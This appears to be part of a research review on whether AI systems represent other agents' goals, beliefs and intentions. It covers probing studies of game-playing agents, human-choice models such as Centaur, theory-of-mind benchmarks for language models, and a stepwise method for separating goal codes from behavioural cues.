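All three agents have the same reward function, so in one sense there were no different goals to decode. The 2018 paper calls the final landmarks "goals", while the journal version calls them "intentions", which it defines as plans to cover a specific landmark. The second term is closer to what the label measures.

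A goal label would have to be set before the episode starts and not depend on its outcome. Researchers could, for example, give each partner a private bonus for reaching one landmark and sometimes block that landmark, so that the partner has to go to another. A probe for the goal should then still predict the bonus landmark, while a probe for the outcome should predict the one the partner reached. The agent would also need a memory, to infer the bonus from the partner's earlier choices, and a task in which the partner's bonus affects the agent's own reward.

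### Codes for an opponent's strategy

*Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game* (Ostrow, Yang and Seo, 2022) probes an agent with a memory, a recurrent network that plays matching pennies. In this game, two players each choose one of two pennies, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The network receives only its own last choice and whether it won. It trained against 310 programs of three classes, facing a new opponent every 150 trials without being told which one it was. Some programs repeat a fixed pattern of up to six choices, some apply a formula to recent choices and results, and some look for biases in the agent's play.

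A linear classifier could identify from the network's activations which type of training opponent the agent was facing, with 95 per cent accuracy after 20 trials and 100 per cent after 50. The agent took about 20 trials to adapt its play to a new opponent. The same classifier still worked after the agent had played 450 trials against other opponents, so the network encoded a familiar type in the same way when the agent faced it again.

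The researchers then shifted the activations from the region for one opponent to the region for another, using only directions that don't feed straight into the choice of penny. The agent's reward fell to the level of random play, so its play depended on that part of its state. But Ostrow and colleagues measured reward, not whether the agent began to play the strategy that suits the other opponent. Reward would fall if the agent had switched strategies, but also if the shift had merely scrambled the network's state. In a conference abstract on this work, *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics*, Ostrow (2022) adds that the code and adaptive play emerged together over training, and describes such a code as a rudimentary form of theory of mind.

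A code of this kind describes how an opponent chooses, not what it is trying to achieve. Every opponent in matching pennies that has a goal is trying to win, and the ones that repeat a pattern have no goal, so differences in goals can't explain why the classifier could separate them. The network's codes for unfamiliar opponents also suggest that it sorts them by style of play. It gave 129 of 193 a code close to that of some training opponent, and one class of opponents that learn from reward got codes very similar to those of training opponents that choose by other rules.

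Changing the payoffs would distinguish a goal code from a strategy code. Suppose winning with one of the pennies becomes worth twice as much to the opponent. An opponent that wants to win will adjust its play, unlike one that repeats a pattern. A network with a goal code could predict the opponent's response from the new payoffs, if it received them as input. A network with a strategy code, like one with a cached policy, would have to observe the opponent again.

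Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also decoded which opponent an agent was facing. They trained a linear classifier on 1,600 episodes and tested it on another 400. In all three games, it identified the opponent better from the encodings of trained networks than from those of an untrained one. In Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker, accuracy with the untrained network stayed near chance, so nearly all the information about the opponent came from training. One of the successful encoders had learned only to predict the agent's own future reward. The label was again the opponent's identity, which covers its habits as well as any goals it might have.

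### Abilities, hidden cards and future rewards

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) investigated when agents store information about their partners without being trained to. Their recurrent agents played Overcooked with partners that could do two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. The partners differed in how long they had to pause between actions in each job. The agent could set its partner's job at every step, so it benefited from finding out which job the partner did faster.

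Researchers trained linear probes to read each partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode the probes did no better than one trained on random data, but they improved as the agent spent time with its partner. The researchers also probed a network trained with only one partner, and a network that met the full range of partners but couldn't assign jobs. The probes did best on the original agent, which met varied partners and could assign their jobs. They did worst on the network that couldn't assign jobs, so meeting varied partners was not enough by itself.

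Probe accuracy rose during the episode in all three networks, even the one trained with a single partner, whose training never required it to tell partners apart. A fast partner changes what the agent sees, and a recurrent network retains traces of its inputs. These traces probably account for part of any probe's accuracy here, so the difference between the networks is more informative than the accuracy for any one of them.

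In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. The agent switched the new partner to the job it did better, and its memory moved towards the states typical of that kind of partner. This is how a representation of a partner's abilities should behave, but the agent never has to infer what the partner is trying to do, because it decides which job the partner does. The researchers didn't alter the memory to see whether the agent would assign jobs differently. They suggest starting an agent with the memory from an earlier episode to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner.

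Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, trained pairs of agents to act within a short time of each other, in a task modelled on one they had given to mice. Information about the partner grew stronger in the agents' recurrent networks, and some units came to encode "hold" and "proceed". Disrupting those units made the agents cooperate less well. But the units encode the agent's own decision, and since both agents always seek the same joint reward, neither has a reason to infer what the other wants.

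Card games let researchers probe an agent for hidden facts that its opponent knows. Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, trained an agent to play Indian rummy, in which each player holds 13 cards, and probed it for the opponent's hand over 6,000 games. The 13 cards the probe ranked as most likely included 47.2 per cent of the opponent's hand, or about six cards. A baseline that spreads probability evenly over all unseen cards found 37.3 per cent, or just under five.

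This baseline is too weak to show that the network infers much. The agent sees which cards the opponent takes from the face-up pile, and each stays in the opponent's hand until the opponent discards it. The network's input records these cards, but the baseline treats them as unseen. Mohan thinks the activations go "beyond what public information alone can determine", but everything the network receives about the opponent is public. Comparing the results with a probe of the raw input, like the one Matiisen and colleagues used, would show how much the network had inferred. One could also try to decode which combination of cards the opponent was collecting, which is closer to its goal.

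Other agents discard this kind of information. *SkyNet* (2026) compares a planning agent for games with hidden information, also called SkyNet, with a baseline agent that lacks its additional training outputs. Probes of the baseline agent predicted the total of the opponent's hidden cards no better than always guessing the average, which would give an R² of 0. Adding the training outputs wasn't enough to change this. R² became modestly positive only after a further step that adjusts the internal state to the agent's own point of view.

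*Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives a reason to expect such failures. Information about teammates may not directly affect an agent's own reward, so an agent trained on reward alone could overlook it. The method therefore trains each agent's hidden state to predict its teammates' movements and future rewards. Decoding those predictions from the hidden state afterwards shows only that the training worked. A teammate's expected reward also differs from its reward function, since two teammates may both be about to earn 5 points, one for reaching a pink object and the other for reaching a green one.

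### Goals assigned in advance

Linear probes have recovered subgoals from a network trained only to predict. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a transformer learned from records of goal-directed behaviour in a gridworld. Each task was a sequence of subgoals, but the records didn't mark them. Probes could still read the subgoals from the transformer's activations, although they did worse on versions trained for more than 100,000 steps. The transformer was predicting behaviour rather than playing with a partner.

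A small experiment in the blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* comes closest to supplying the label that Matiisen and colleagues' test lacked. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9 × 7 grid, and each must reach a goal at the end of one of three corridors. They lose reward if they collide in a corridor. Each agent receives its own goal before it moves but never receives its partner's, so it has to infer its partner's goal from the partner's movements.

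The probe's F1 score for the partner's target corridor was 0.344 at the start, about what guessing would give, and 0.903 by the fifth step. The low starting score means that the agent's own goal and the starting positions revealed little about the partner's target. But each goal has its own corridor, and after five steps a partner has probably lined up with the right one, so the probe may be picking up the partner's position rather than its goal. The experiment had no blocked corridors or detours to separate the partner's goal from its direction of travel, and the post reports no probe of the partner's position alone.

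The post also describes an intervention intended to make the agent act as if its partner were going to a given corridor. During play, its author added the probe's direction for that corridor to the agent's memory. The agent's next-action probabilities shifted slightly, but its route didn't change. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random direction, 1.35 times as large. The post suggests that the agent's policy reads the partner's goal from a different part of its state. Another possibility is that the policy made little use of the goal.

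Both agents had the same network weights, which the post treats as a serious flaw. Each agent still had to infer its partner's private goal from the partner's moves, but it had only learned to predict a copy of itself. A partner with the same goals but different habits would be a harder test.

Decoding experiments show that agents trained only on reward can store lasting facts about other players, such as their speed or style of play. In matching pennies, they also show that the agent's play depends on those stored facts. They haven't yet shown the same for a partner's goal. None of them combines partners that sometimes fail to reach a privately assigned goal with an intervention that makes the agent respond as if that goal had changed.

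## Models that predict people: human-choice models and language models

People are harder to study than gridworld agents because researchers don't set people's goals in code. But they have far more records of what people do, and they train networks much larger than ToMnet on those records. Some of these networks predict people well but show little sign of representing goals. Others can report a person's belief or intention but fail to use it when predicting or responding to what that person does.

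### Centaur and the missing instructions

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, was trained on Psych-101, a set of written transcripts from 160 experiments with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. A typical transcript gives the instructions and then what the participant saw, chose and won on each trial. Training penalised only errors in predicting the participants' choices, so Centaur learned the same kind of task as an observer network.

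On participants it hadn't trained on, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, against 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for psychologists' task-specific models. This means that Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 for Llama and 57 for the specialised models (a loss of L corresponds to a probability of e^(−L)). Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one experiment. It also did better on a familiar task with a new cover story, and on a game with three slot machines after training that included games with two machines and with more than three.

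This accuracy is weak evidence that a model represents goals, since many of the experiments give every participant the same goal, such as winning as many points as possible. Participants differ mainly in how fast they learn, how much they explore and how often they repeat earlier choices. The goal is in the instructions, so critics tested what happens when the instructions are removed.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had fitted people best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to output the letter J at every choice, or deleted everything except the participant's past choices. Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it had only the past choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur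 relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't understand the instructions. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, likewise attribute much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the sequence of choices.

The test with the misleading instruction is weaker than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do rather than obey the prompt. The transcript shows that the participant has often pressed other keys, so a good observer would infer that this person isn't following the instruction. The trial descriptions also reveal most of the task, for example that planting a certain tree would have earned 50 points. The condition with only past choices is stronger evidence because it removes the task entirely. But Centaur did significantly worse in every altered condition than with the full transcript, so it was using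 some of the information Liu and Ding removed.

The fullest answer to these critics comes from outside Centaur's team. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information in stages across 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − loss after removal) / (ln k − original loss)

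where k is the number of options. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. Across eight models, it averaged 0.84 without the instructions. It fell to −0.12 when Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of each trial with vague phrases such as "some points", and to −0.26 when only the choices and a minimal instruction remained. With two options and an original loss of 0.44, an R of 0.84 means a loss of 0.48, and −0.12 means 0.72, slightly worse than the 0.69 that comes from guessing.

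So the strong version of the critique, that these models can make their predictions from past choices alone, fails for most of the experiments. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the predictions in a task where each trial is independent, but it did change them in one where each offer depends on the previous answer. Still, the models were trained on full transcripts, not vague ones. Scores below chance mean that the models often gave high probability to wrong choices, perhaps partly because the input was unfamiliar. A model trained on choices alone might have done much better.

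Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations*, trained such models on simulated choosers whose rules were known. In one condition, the chooser picks among four options based on the rewards it has learned to expect, but makes one choice in ten at random. A language model fine-tuned on choices and rewards had a loss of 0.39, and one fine-tuned on choices alone reached 0.48, compared with 1.39 for random guessing. Rewards drive this chooser, but its past choices already show which option has been giving high rewards.

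Xie then gave the language model that had trained with rewards a different chooser's rewards, but kept the choices the same. This raised the loss by 2.07 under the chooser's true rule, but by only 0.19 under the language model. Someone using the language model to understand the chooser would have wrongly concluded that rewards barely mattered. A simple reinforcement-learning model predicted the choices less well, with a loss of 0.56, but its probabilities changed more like the chooser's when the rewards changed. In a second task, the language model did better on both measures, so a model can predict accurately and also respond to the right causes, though neither guarantees the other.

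Centaur's range is also narrower than its first tests suggested. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-201, a successor dataset with about 25.9 million responses. On 18 of its experiments that were absent from training, only three of Oh and Gobet's fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that a specialised model beat Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must notice that a sorting rule has changed. When Centaur made its own choices on this test, it kept giving old responses more than people do. Relying on sequences of past choices would probably produce this kind of mistake, but the result doesn't establish that this was the cause.

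### Pedestrians and drivers

Forecasting how people move offers a simpler comparison, because the alternative to inferring a goal is to assume that the person keeps moving at the same speed in the same direction. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2020) compared this rule with the neural networks of the time. The rule matched or beat them on a standard set of pedestrian recordings, though it ignores the surroundings, other people and all of the person's own movement before the last step.

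The forecasts covered 4.8 seconds, in which someone walking at 1.3 metres per second travels about six metres. People with different destinations often take the same path over that distance. The destination matters when their paths diverge, and those moments are a small part of the data.

Other researchers have improved accuracy by predicting an end point first and then the path to it. *It Is Not the Journey but the Destination* (Mangalam, Girase and colleagues, 2020) reported errors about 21 per cent lower than the previous best on one pedestrian benchmark and 41 per cent lower on another. *TNT: Target-driveN Trajectory Prediction* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar method to traffic, with candidate end points for cars placed along the lanes. End points are useful at a junction, where a car has a few sensible places to go and extrapolating its motion may not predict any of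 them.

But these end points are where the person or car will be a few seconds later. For someone walking to a station 300 metres away, the end point is in the middle of the pavement. The pedestrian scores also counted only the best of twenty predictions, so a network scores better by spreading its predictions over several directions, even if it can't identify which one the person wants. Doering and colleagues' campus networks, which predict where a whole walk will end, come closer to inferring a goal.

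### Stating a belief and using it

Language models can be asked directly about beliefs. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) showed that their early successes were fragile. In one story, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn that she can't see into. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate. When the bag was made transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 per cent. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 predicted that Mark, who had moved the cat himself, would also think it was in the basket. The rule "people think things are where they used to be" would produce the same answers about John and Mark.

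Later models usually identify a character's belief correctly but then fail to use it to predict or judge what the character does. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with very short stories. In one, Mary takes a can containing mouldy crisps to the supermarket checkout. The model has to answer whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. GPT-4o correctly answered about 95 per cent of the questions about what characters knew, but only 49.5 per cent of those about what they would do and 15.3 per cent of those about whether their actions were reasonable. When the researchers reminded it of its own answer about the character's knowledge and prompted it to reason about mental states, the last two scores rose to 93.5 and 94.7 per cent. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, only partly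 closed the gap between the knowledge score and the other two.

GPT-4o evidently had enough information to predict the action, since it needed only a reminder. In the terms used for observer networks, its answer about knowledge behaved like an output that branches off from the rest of the computation, because its action prediction didn't depend on that answer until the prompt included it.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues draw a related distinction in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*. They call the ability to predict what others will do *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to adapt sensibly to them *functional* theory of mind. A player who correctly predicts that an opponent will always play rock, but keeps playing scissors, has literal but not functional theory of mind. The researchers found that several open models could predict partners well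 but adapted poorly even to very simple ones. They argue that we can usually infer one ability from the other in people, because people reason fairly consistently across questions, but that language models often lack this consistency.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models. It uses "literal" a little differently, to mean answering questions about what a partner knows. Agents in a simulated house each have private information, access to only some rooms and a limited number of messages. For instance, one agent may have to put a bowl on a table and make sure another agent knows it is there. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so that failures wouldn't just reflect trouble with moving objects. The table gives average percentage scores for four of the seven models, as of May 2026.

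| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions, standard | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

None of the seven models completed any hard task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but can't reliably act on it. The results on the hard tasks fit that conclusion, but a program wrote those tasks using examples that were mostly failures of current models, so the low completion rates partly reflect how the tasks were made. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models showed the opposite pattern, completing tasks more often than they answered the belief questions correctly. They may have coordinated through habits, such as announcing every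 discovery, that don't require explicitly tracking what a partner knows.

### Persuasion without planning

A persuader has to change another's beliefs as well as react to them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), Moore, Cooper and colleagues paired a persuader who had full information about three policy proposals with a target who lacked four of the nine relevant facts. The persuader had to choose which facts to reveal so that the target would pick proposal A.

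Suppose the target cares equally about safety and speed, and counts unknown effects as zero. Proposal A improves safety, B improves both, and C improves safety but reduces speed. At first the target knows only that C improves safety and that A has no effect on speed. The table gives the value the target places on each proposal.

| Proposal | At first | After learning A's safety and C's speed | After learning everything |
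|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Revealing everything therefore fails, and so does revealing the wrong two facts. In the first experiment, the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts and answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see what the target knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find this out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

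In *SimpleToM*, GPT-4o identified the relevant belief but didn't apply it, whereas o3 could apply beliefs and values it was given but didn't find them out for itself. When people took the target's place, o3 persuaded them more successfully than human persuaders did. Moore and colleagues think it used rhetoric and other strategies that don't require working out what a particular person believes. A high success rate at persuasion is therefore poor evidence that a model represents its target's mind, just as a high reward in a game is poor evidence that an agent represents its opponent's goal.

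### How much of a belief test is about belief

Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because a model may fail a question about someone's belief only because it has lost track of who was in the room or which cupboard was open. To separate this cause from others, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, had a language model translate each story into a formal list of events. A conventional program then worked out the state of the world after each event, and the language model answered the question using this record.

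On MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people looking for things in a house, GPT-4o's overall score rose from 61.4 to 88.3 per cent, above the human score of 82.5. Most of the gain was on questions about goals.

| Model | Belief questions, unaided | Belief questions, with record | Goal questions, unaided | Goal questions, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 91.0 | 43.5 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 51.5 | 89.0 |
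| Kimi K2 | 70.6 | 80.3 | 42.0 | 68.7 |

To infer a person's goal from their search, an observer needs to know what the person saw and left behind at each stop. Someone who opens a fridge, sees an apple and leaves it there probably isn't looking for an apple. The models seem to have made this inference reasonably well once they had an accurate account of the search.

Yi and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks mainly measure reading and state tracking, not reasoning about beliefs. This is a slight overstatement, because their record includes which objects each person has seen and which remarks each has heard, which is most of what a belief variable would need to contain. The program was therefore doing part of the belief reasoning. Some errors remained even with the record. The researchers inspected 40 and attributed 27 to faulty reasoning from a correct record. In one, Karen had seen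 chips in the microwave and left them there, and GPT-4o inferred that she was looking for chips.

### Beliefs and intentions in the activations

A model's answers can't settle whether it stores a character's belief but doesn't use it, or never forms a representation of that belief, so some researchers have examined models' activations. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained linear probes on the activations of open language models reading short false-belief stories. The probes could decode whether a statement was true from the character's point of view and, separately, whether it was true in the story. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions sharply changed the models' accuracy on belief questions, so the models were using something in those directions. This change in accuracy is stronger evidence than decoding alone, but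 weaker than making a model answer as if a character held one particular belief instead of another.

Kwon (*They Infer What You Meant*, July 2026) tested whether language models represent the intention of the person writing to them. The test messages came in pairs that ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." An earlier sentence implied that the sender wanted either recognition or criticism. Kwon trained a probe on seven ways of wording these intentions and tested it on an eighth. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the probe was right 74 per cent of the time at an early layer and 100 per cent at a later one. A classifier that used only the words was right 48 per cent of the time.

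The rise from layer to layer suggests that the model computes the intention, since a signal in the wording would be available from the start. Kwon also checked several other explanations:

- The probe might have detected that the sender was making a request. It still scored 90 to 100 per cent across four models when both kinds of message contained one.
- It might have needed an explicit statement of what the sender wanted. When the sender mentioned only that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio, it scored 87 to 95 per cent across six models, against 65 for the words alone.
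- It might have detected warmth. A probe trained on warm messages still got 63 to 83 per cent on neutral ones, so warmth explains part of the signal at most.

The probe also worked on two models that had been trained only to predict text, before any training as assistants. This suggests that learning to predict can produce a representation of someone's goal, at least when the training data, unlike gridworld data, is full of people stating and pursuing their aims.

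All six models in the main comparison encoded the intention, but three of them often didn't act on it. When people were looking for recognition, these three withheld unwanted feedback only 57 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 82 to 93 per cent for the other three. The intention may still have influenced the lower-scoring models' replies but been outweighed by training that favours offering help.

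Kwon then shifted the activations of Qwen2.5-3B towards "recognition", which raised the rate of recognition from 65 to 98 per cent. None of 48 random shifts of the same size had as large an effect. The shift that worked was not the first one Kwon tried, and it used a different direction and a later layer than the one where the probe did best. It also reduced feedback to people who had asked for blunt criticism, from about 80 per cent of them to about 10 in the two smaller Qwen models.

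We should expect that result whether the shift changed the model's estimate of what the sender wanted or just suppressed feedback. Kwon argues for the first explanation because the direction was nearly at right angles to one that separated replies with feedback from replies without it. But the estimate of that second direction was noisy, so this doesn't rule out that the shift just suppressed feedback.

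Results were weaker for another pair of intentions, wanting sympathy and wanting a solution. Kwon could decode which one the sender had with 71 to 86 per cent accuracy, compared with 57 per cent from the words alone. But in the two models tested, random shifts changed the replies as much as shifts along the learned direction did, so there is no evidence yet that the replies depend on that direction.

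## How a probe could separate goal tracking from behavioural regularity

Few studies have both decoded another agent's goal from a network and changed the network's output by editing the same internal state. A test could do both, and also check the state in new layouts, in five steps.

For example, an observer network might watch one episode of an agent and then predict its path in a new grid. Half the agents want the pink object and half want the green one, and each takes its favourite whenever it can. The network might have a goal variable with the values pink and green, or it might store a behavioural regularity that usually goes along with the goal, such as the side the agent walked to. The same steps apply to an agent that plays a game with a partner, provided that the partner has a private goal from the start and that this goal affects what the agent should do.

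A probe needs a label for each case, which researchers can take from the agent's code in a simulation. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for the variables that inverse-planning models use, such as goals and beliefs. An inverse planner also shows the best accuracy a probe could reach. If an episode makes it only 90 per cent likely that an agent wants pink, a perfect observer will misjudge one such agent in ten, and so will a probe of the observer's goal variable. The scores below assume that the episode leaves no doubt about the agent's goal.

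### Step 1: break the link between goal and cue

Suppose that in training each object stands on its usual side in 90 per cent of trials, pink on the left and green on the right. A probe for the agent's preferred object scores 90 per cent. It could reach that score by reading only the side the agent walked to, because agents that want pink go left in 90 per cent of trials and agents that want green go right in 90 per cent. To test this, the experimenter keeps the probe fixed and changes how often the objects stand on their usual sides. The table gives the probe's expected score in per cent.

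| What the probe reads | Usual sides in 90% of trials | Random sides | Usual sides in 10% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The side | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| The goal | near 100 | near 100 | near 100 |
| The side in half the cases, the goal in the rest | 95 | 75 | 55 |

The reversed trials are worth running even after the random ones. A score of 50 per cent on the random trials could mean that their unfamiliarity disrupted the network and left the probe at chance, but this would not bring the score down to 10 per cent on the reversed trials. The experimenter must not retrain the probe between tests. The side carries 0.53 bits of information about the goal whether the usual arrangement holds in 90 per cent of trials or in 10 per cent, so a probe retrained on the reversed trials would learn the opposite rule and score 90 per cent again.

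A score that falls to 10 per cent shows that this probe reads the side, but the network may also contain a goal code that the probe missed because the side was easier to read. A second probe, trained on trials with random sides, can check this. If it scores 50 per cent on new trials, the activations don't contain the goal in a form that this kind of probe can read.

Networks can also learn both the object and its place. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner region of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time, and three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy.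 An average over all layouts would have hidden this pattern, so it is better to report a probe's scores separately for each kind of layout.

Cues other than the side also need to be separated from the goal. Goals should occur equally often, because otherwise the probe can succeed by always giving the same answer, as it could with the favourite landmarks in *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* To separate the goal from distance, Doering and colleagues made simulated walkers pass close to their least preferred destination on the way to their favourite. As the walker approached the least preferred destination, ToMnet increased the probability it gave that destination, while their own network, HiVAE, kept the probability low. They attribute HiVAE's result to its use of the walker's past preferences, but this explanation is doubtful because they also say that HiVAE treats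 all agents identically.

### Step 2: match the predicted action

A network's later layers contain its forecast of the agent's next move, and in any one layout that forecast can reveal the goal. If pink is on the left and green is on the right, a forecast of "left" means the goal is pink. A probe trained on only a few layouts could learn these combinations of layout and forecast.

Two kinds of comparison can distinguish a code for the goal from a code for the next move. In the first, agents have different goals but make the same next move. For example, if both objects lie beyond a doorway on the left, every agent steps left. A probe that reads only the next move then scores 50 per cent, while one that reads the goal stays near 100 per cent. In the second, agents have the same goal but make different moves, because the pink object is on the left in one grid and on the right in another. The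 experimenter can train the probe only on cases where the agent moves left and test it only on cases where the agent moves right.

The doorway comparison can miss a goal code that a network has. If both goals require the same step, a network trained only to predict the next step can discard the goal before its output, so a probe score of 50 per cent in a late layer doesn't rule out a goal code in an earlier one. In ToMnet, the natural place to look is the character embedding, which ToMnet computes from past episodes alone, so it can't contain a forecast for the new grid. When probing the embedding, the experimenter should instead match the agents' past moves, for instance by comparing two agents that both walked three steps left, one to pink and the other to green.

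Kwon's message pairs, in which both messages end with the same words, are the nearest published equivalent. Kwon applied the probe after those shared words, so any difference in its readings had to come from what the model had computed earlier. In another version, where the wording revealed the intention, the probe scored 100 per cent even at the early layer where it otherwise scored 74 per cent.

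Matching one move doesn't rule out that the observer encodes the whole route, since the routes to pink and green separate beyond the doorway. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, show how much of a route a network can store. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes on to four targets on an 8 × 8 board. They trained probes to read, for each square, whether the agent would later step on to it and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. The decoded directions usually formed paths from boxes to targets. An observer could store a similar map for the agent it watches and pass the doorway comparison without a separate goal variable.

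### Step 3: compare the probe with controls

The agent's history determines its goal in this example, so a powerful enough probe could work out the goal from the raw inputs alone. Training the network can't add to that information, but it can make it easier to read. To measure this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw inputs and on the activations of an untrained copy of the network. If the trained network has a goal variable, a simple probe should do clearly better on its activations than on either of these. If a simple probe can already read the goal from the raw inputs, all three scores will be similar.

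Bush and colleagues found that probes on the trained agent's activations did far better than probes on the raw board. Their smallest probes had 160 parameters and read one square at a time. Letting the probe read a 3 × 3 patch helped a great deal on the raw board but hardly at all on the activations, which suggests that the activations for each square already contained the relevant information from its neighbours. For Mon-Williams and colleagues, an untrained network would have been a harder baseline to beat than the random data they used, because its memory would still retain traces of the partner's behaviour.

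Another control tests the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined probes that read a word's part of speech from a language model. For their *control task*, they gave each word the same random label everywhere it occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results in per cent.

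| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe was only 0.1 points better at the real task but could memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model. The equivalent check for an observer network is to give each agent a random label that stays the same in every episode. A probe that learns these labels is recognising individual agents, and it could learn their goals in the same way. Testing the probe on agents that weren't in its training data prevents memorised goals from raising its accuracy.

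*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation can't contain random labels. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, which made it look the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. If activations identify a word or an agent, they already contain most of what a probe needs to predict the random label assigned to that word or agent.

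A more targeted control shuffles labels only among cases that share the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning, where the cue was a state's position in the chain. In the pink and green example, researchers would shuffle the goal labels among cases with the same side and next move. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use the side and the move, so the difference in performance between it and the real probe measures what the real probe has found beyond those cues.

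A probe study also needs to measure chance accuracy. With 120 messages and two possible intentions, Kwon's probes reached 56 to 61 per cent accuracy at the three reported layers when the labels were shuffled, although guessing would average 50 per cent.

Controls matter most when the decoder is powerful. *CoSToM* (2026), for example, looks for beliefs, desires and intentions in a language model by passing its activations to a second copy of the model and asking that copy questions. It treats correct answers as evidence that the activations contain these mental states, but the activations might contain only the facts of the conversation, from which the second copy infers the mental states itself.

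### Step 4: move the goal code to another agent

The next step is to change the supposed goal code and see what the network predicts. Let h_A be the activations for an agent that wants pink and h_B those for an agent that wants green. If P is the operation that keeps only the directions of the supposed goal code, the edited activations are

h′ = h_A − P h_A + P h_B

The edited embeddings contain agent B's goal code and everything else from agent A. This is more precise than the shuffle in the ToMnet experiments, which replaced the whole embedding.

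Suppose that B walked left to green in the episode the network watched. In the new grid, green is above the starting cell, pink is below it and nothing is on the left. Before the edit, the network predicts that A will go down. The prediction should change to up if the edit transferred B's goal, or to left if it transferred B's route. If the network is instead an agent playing with a partner, researchers should check whether it switches to the move that best suits a partner who wants green, because a fall in reward alone is ambiguous.

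Mini and colleagues ran an experiment of this type on their maze agent's own goal. They found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network have activation maps that track the cheese's position. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. At the square where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, this changed its most likely move in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. If the channels encoded only the cheese's position, the second swap would have changed nothing. The 40 per cent isn't a success rate, because the same move may lead to both the old and new positions. Counting how often the agent made the move that leads to the new position would be more informative.

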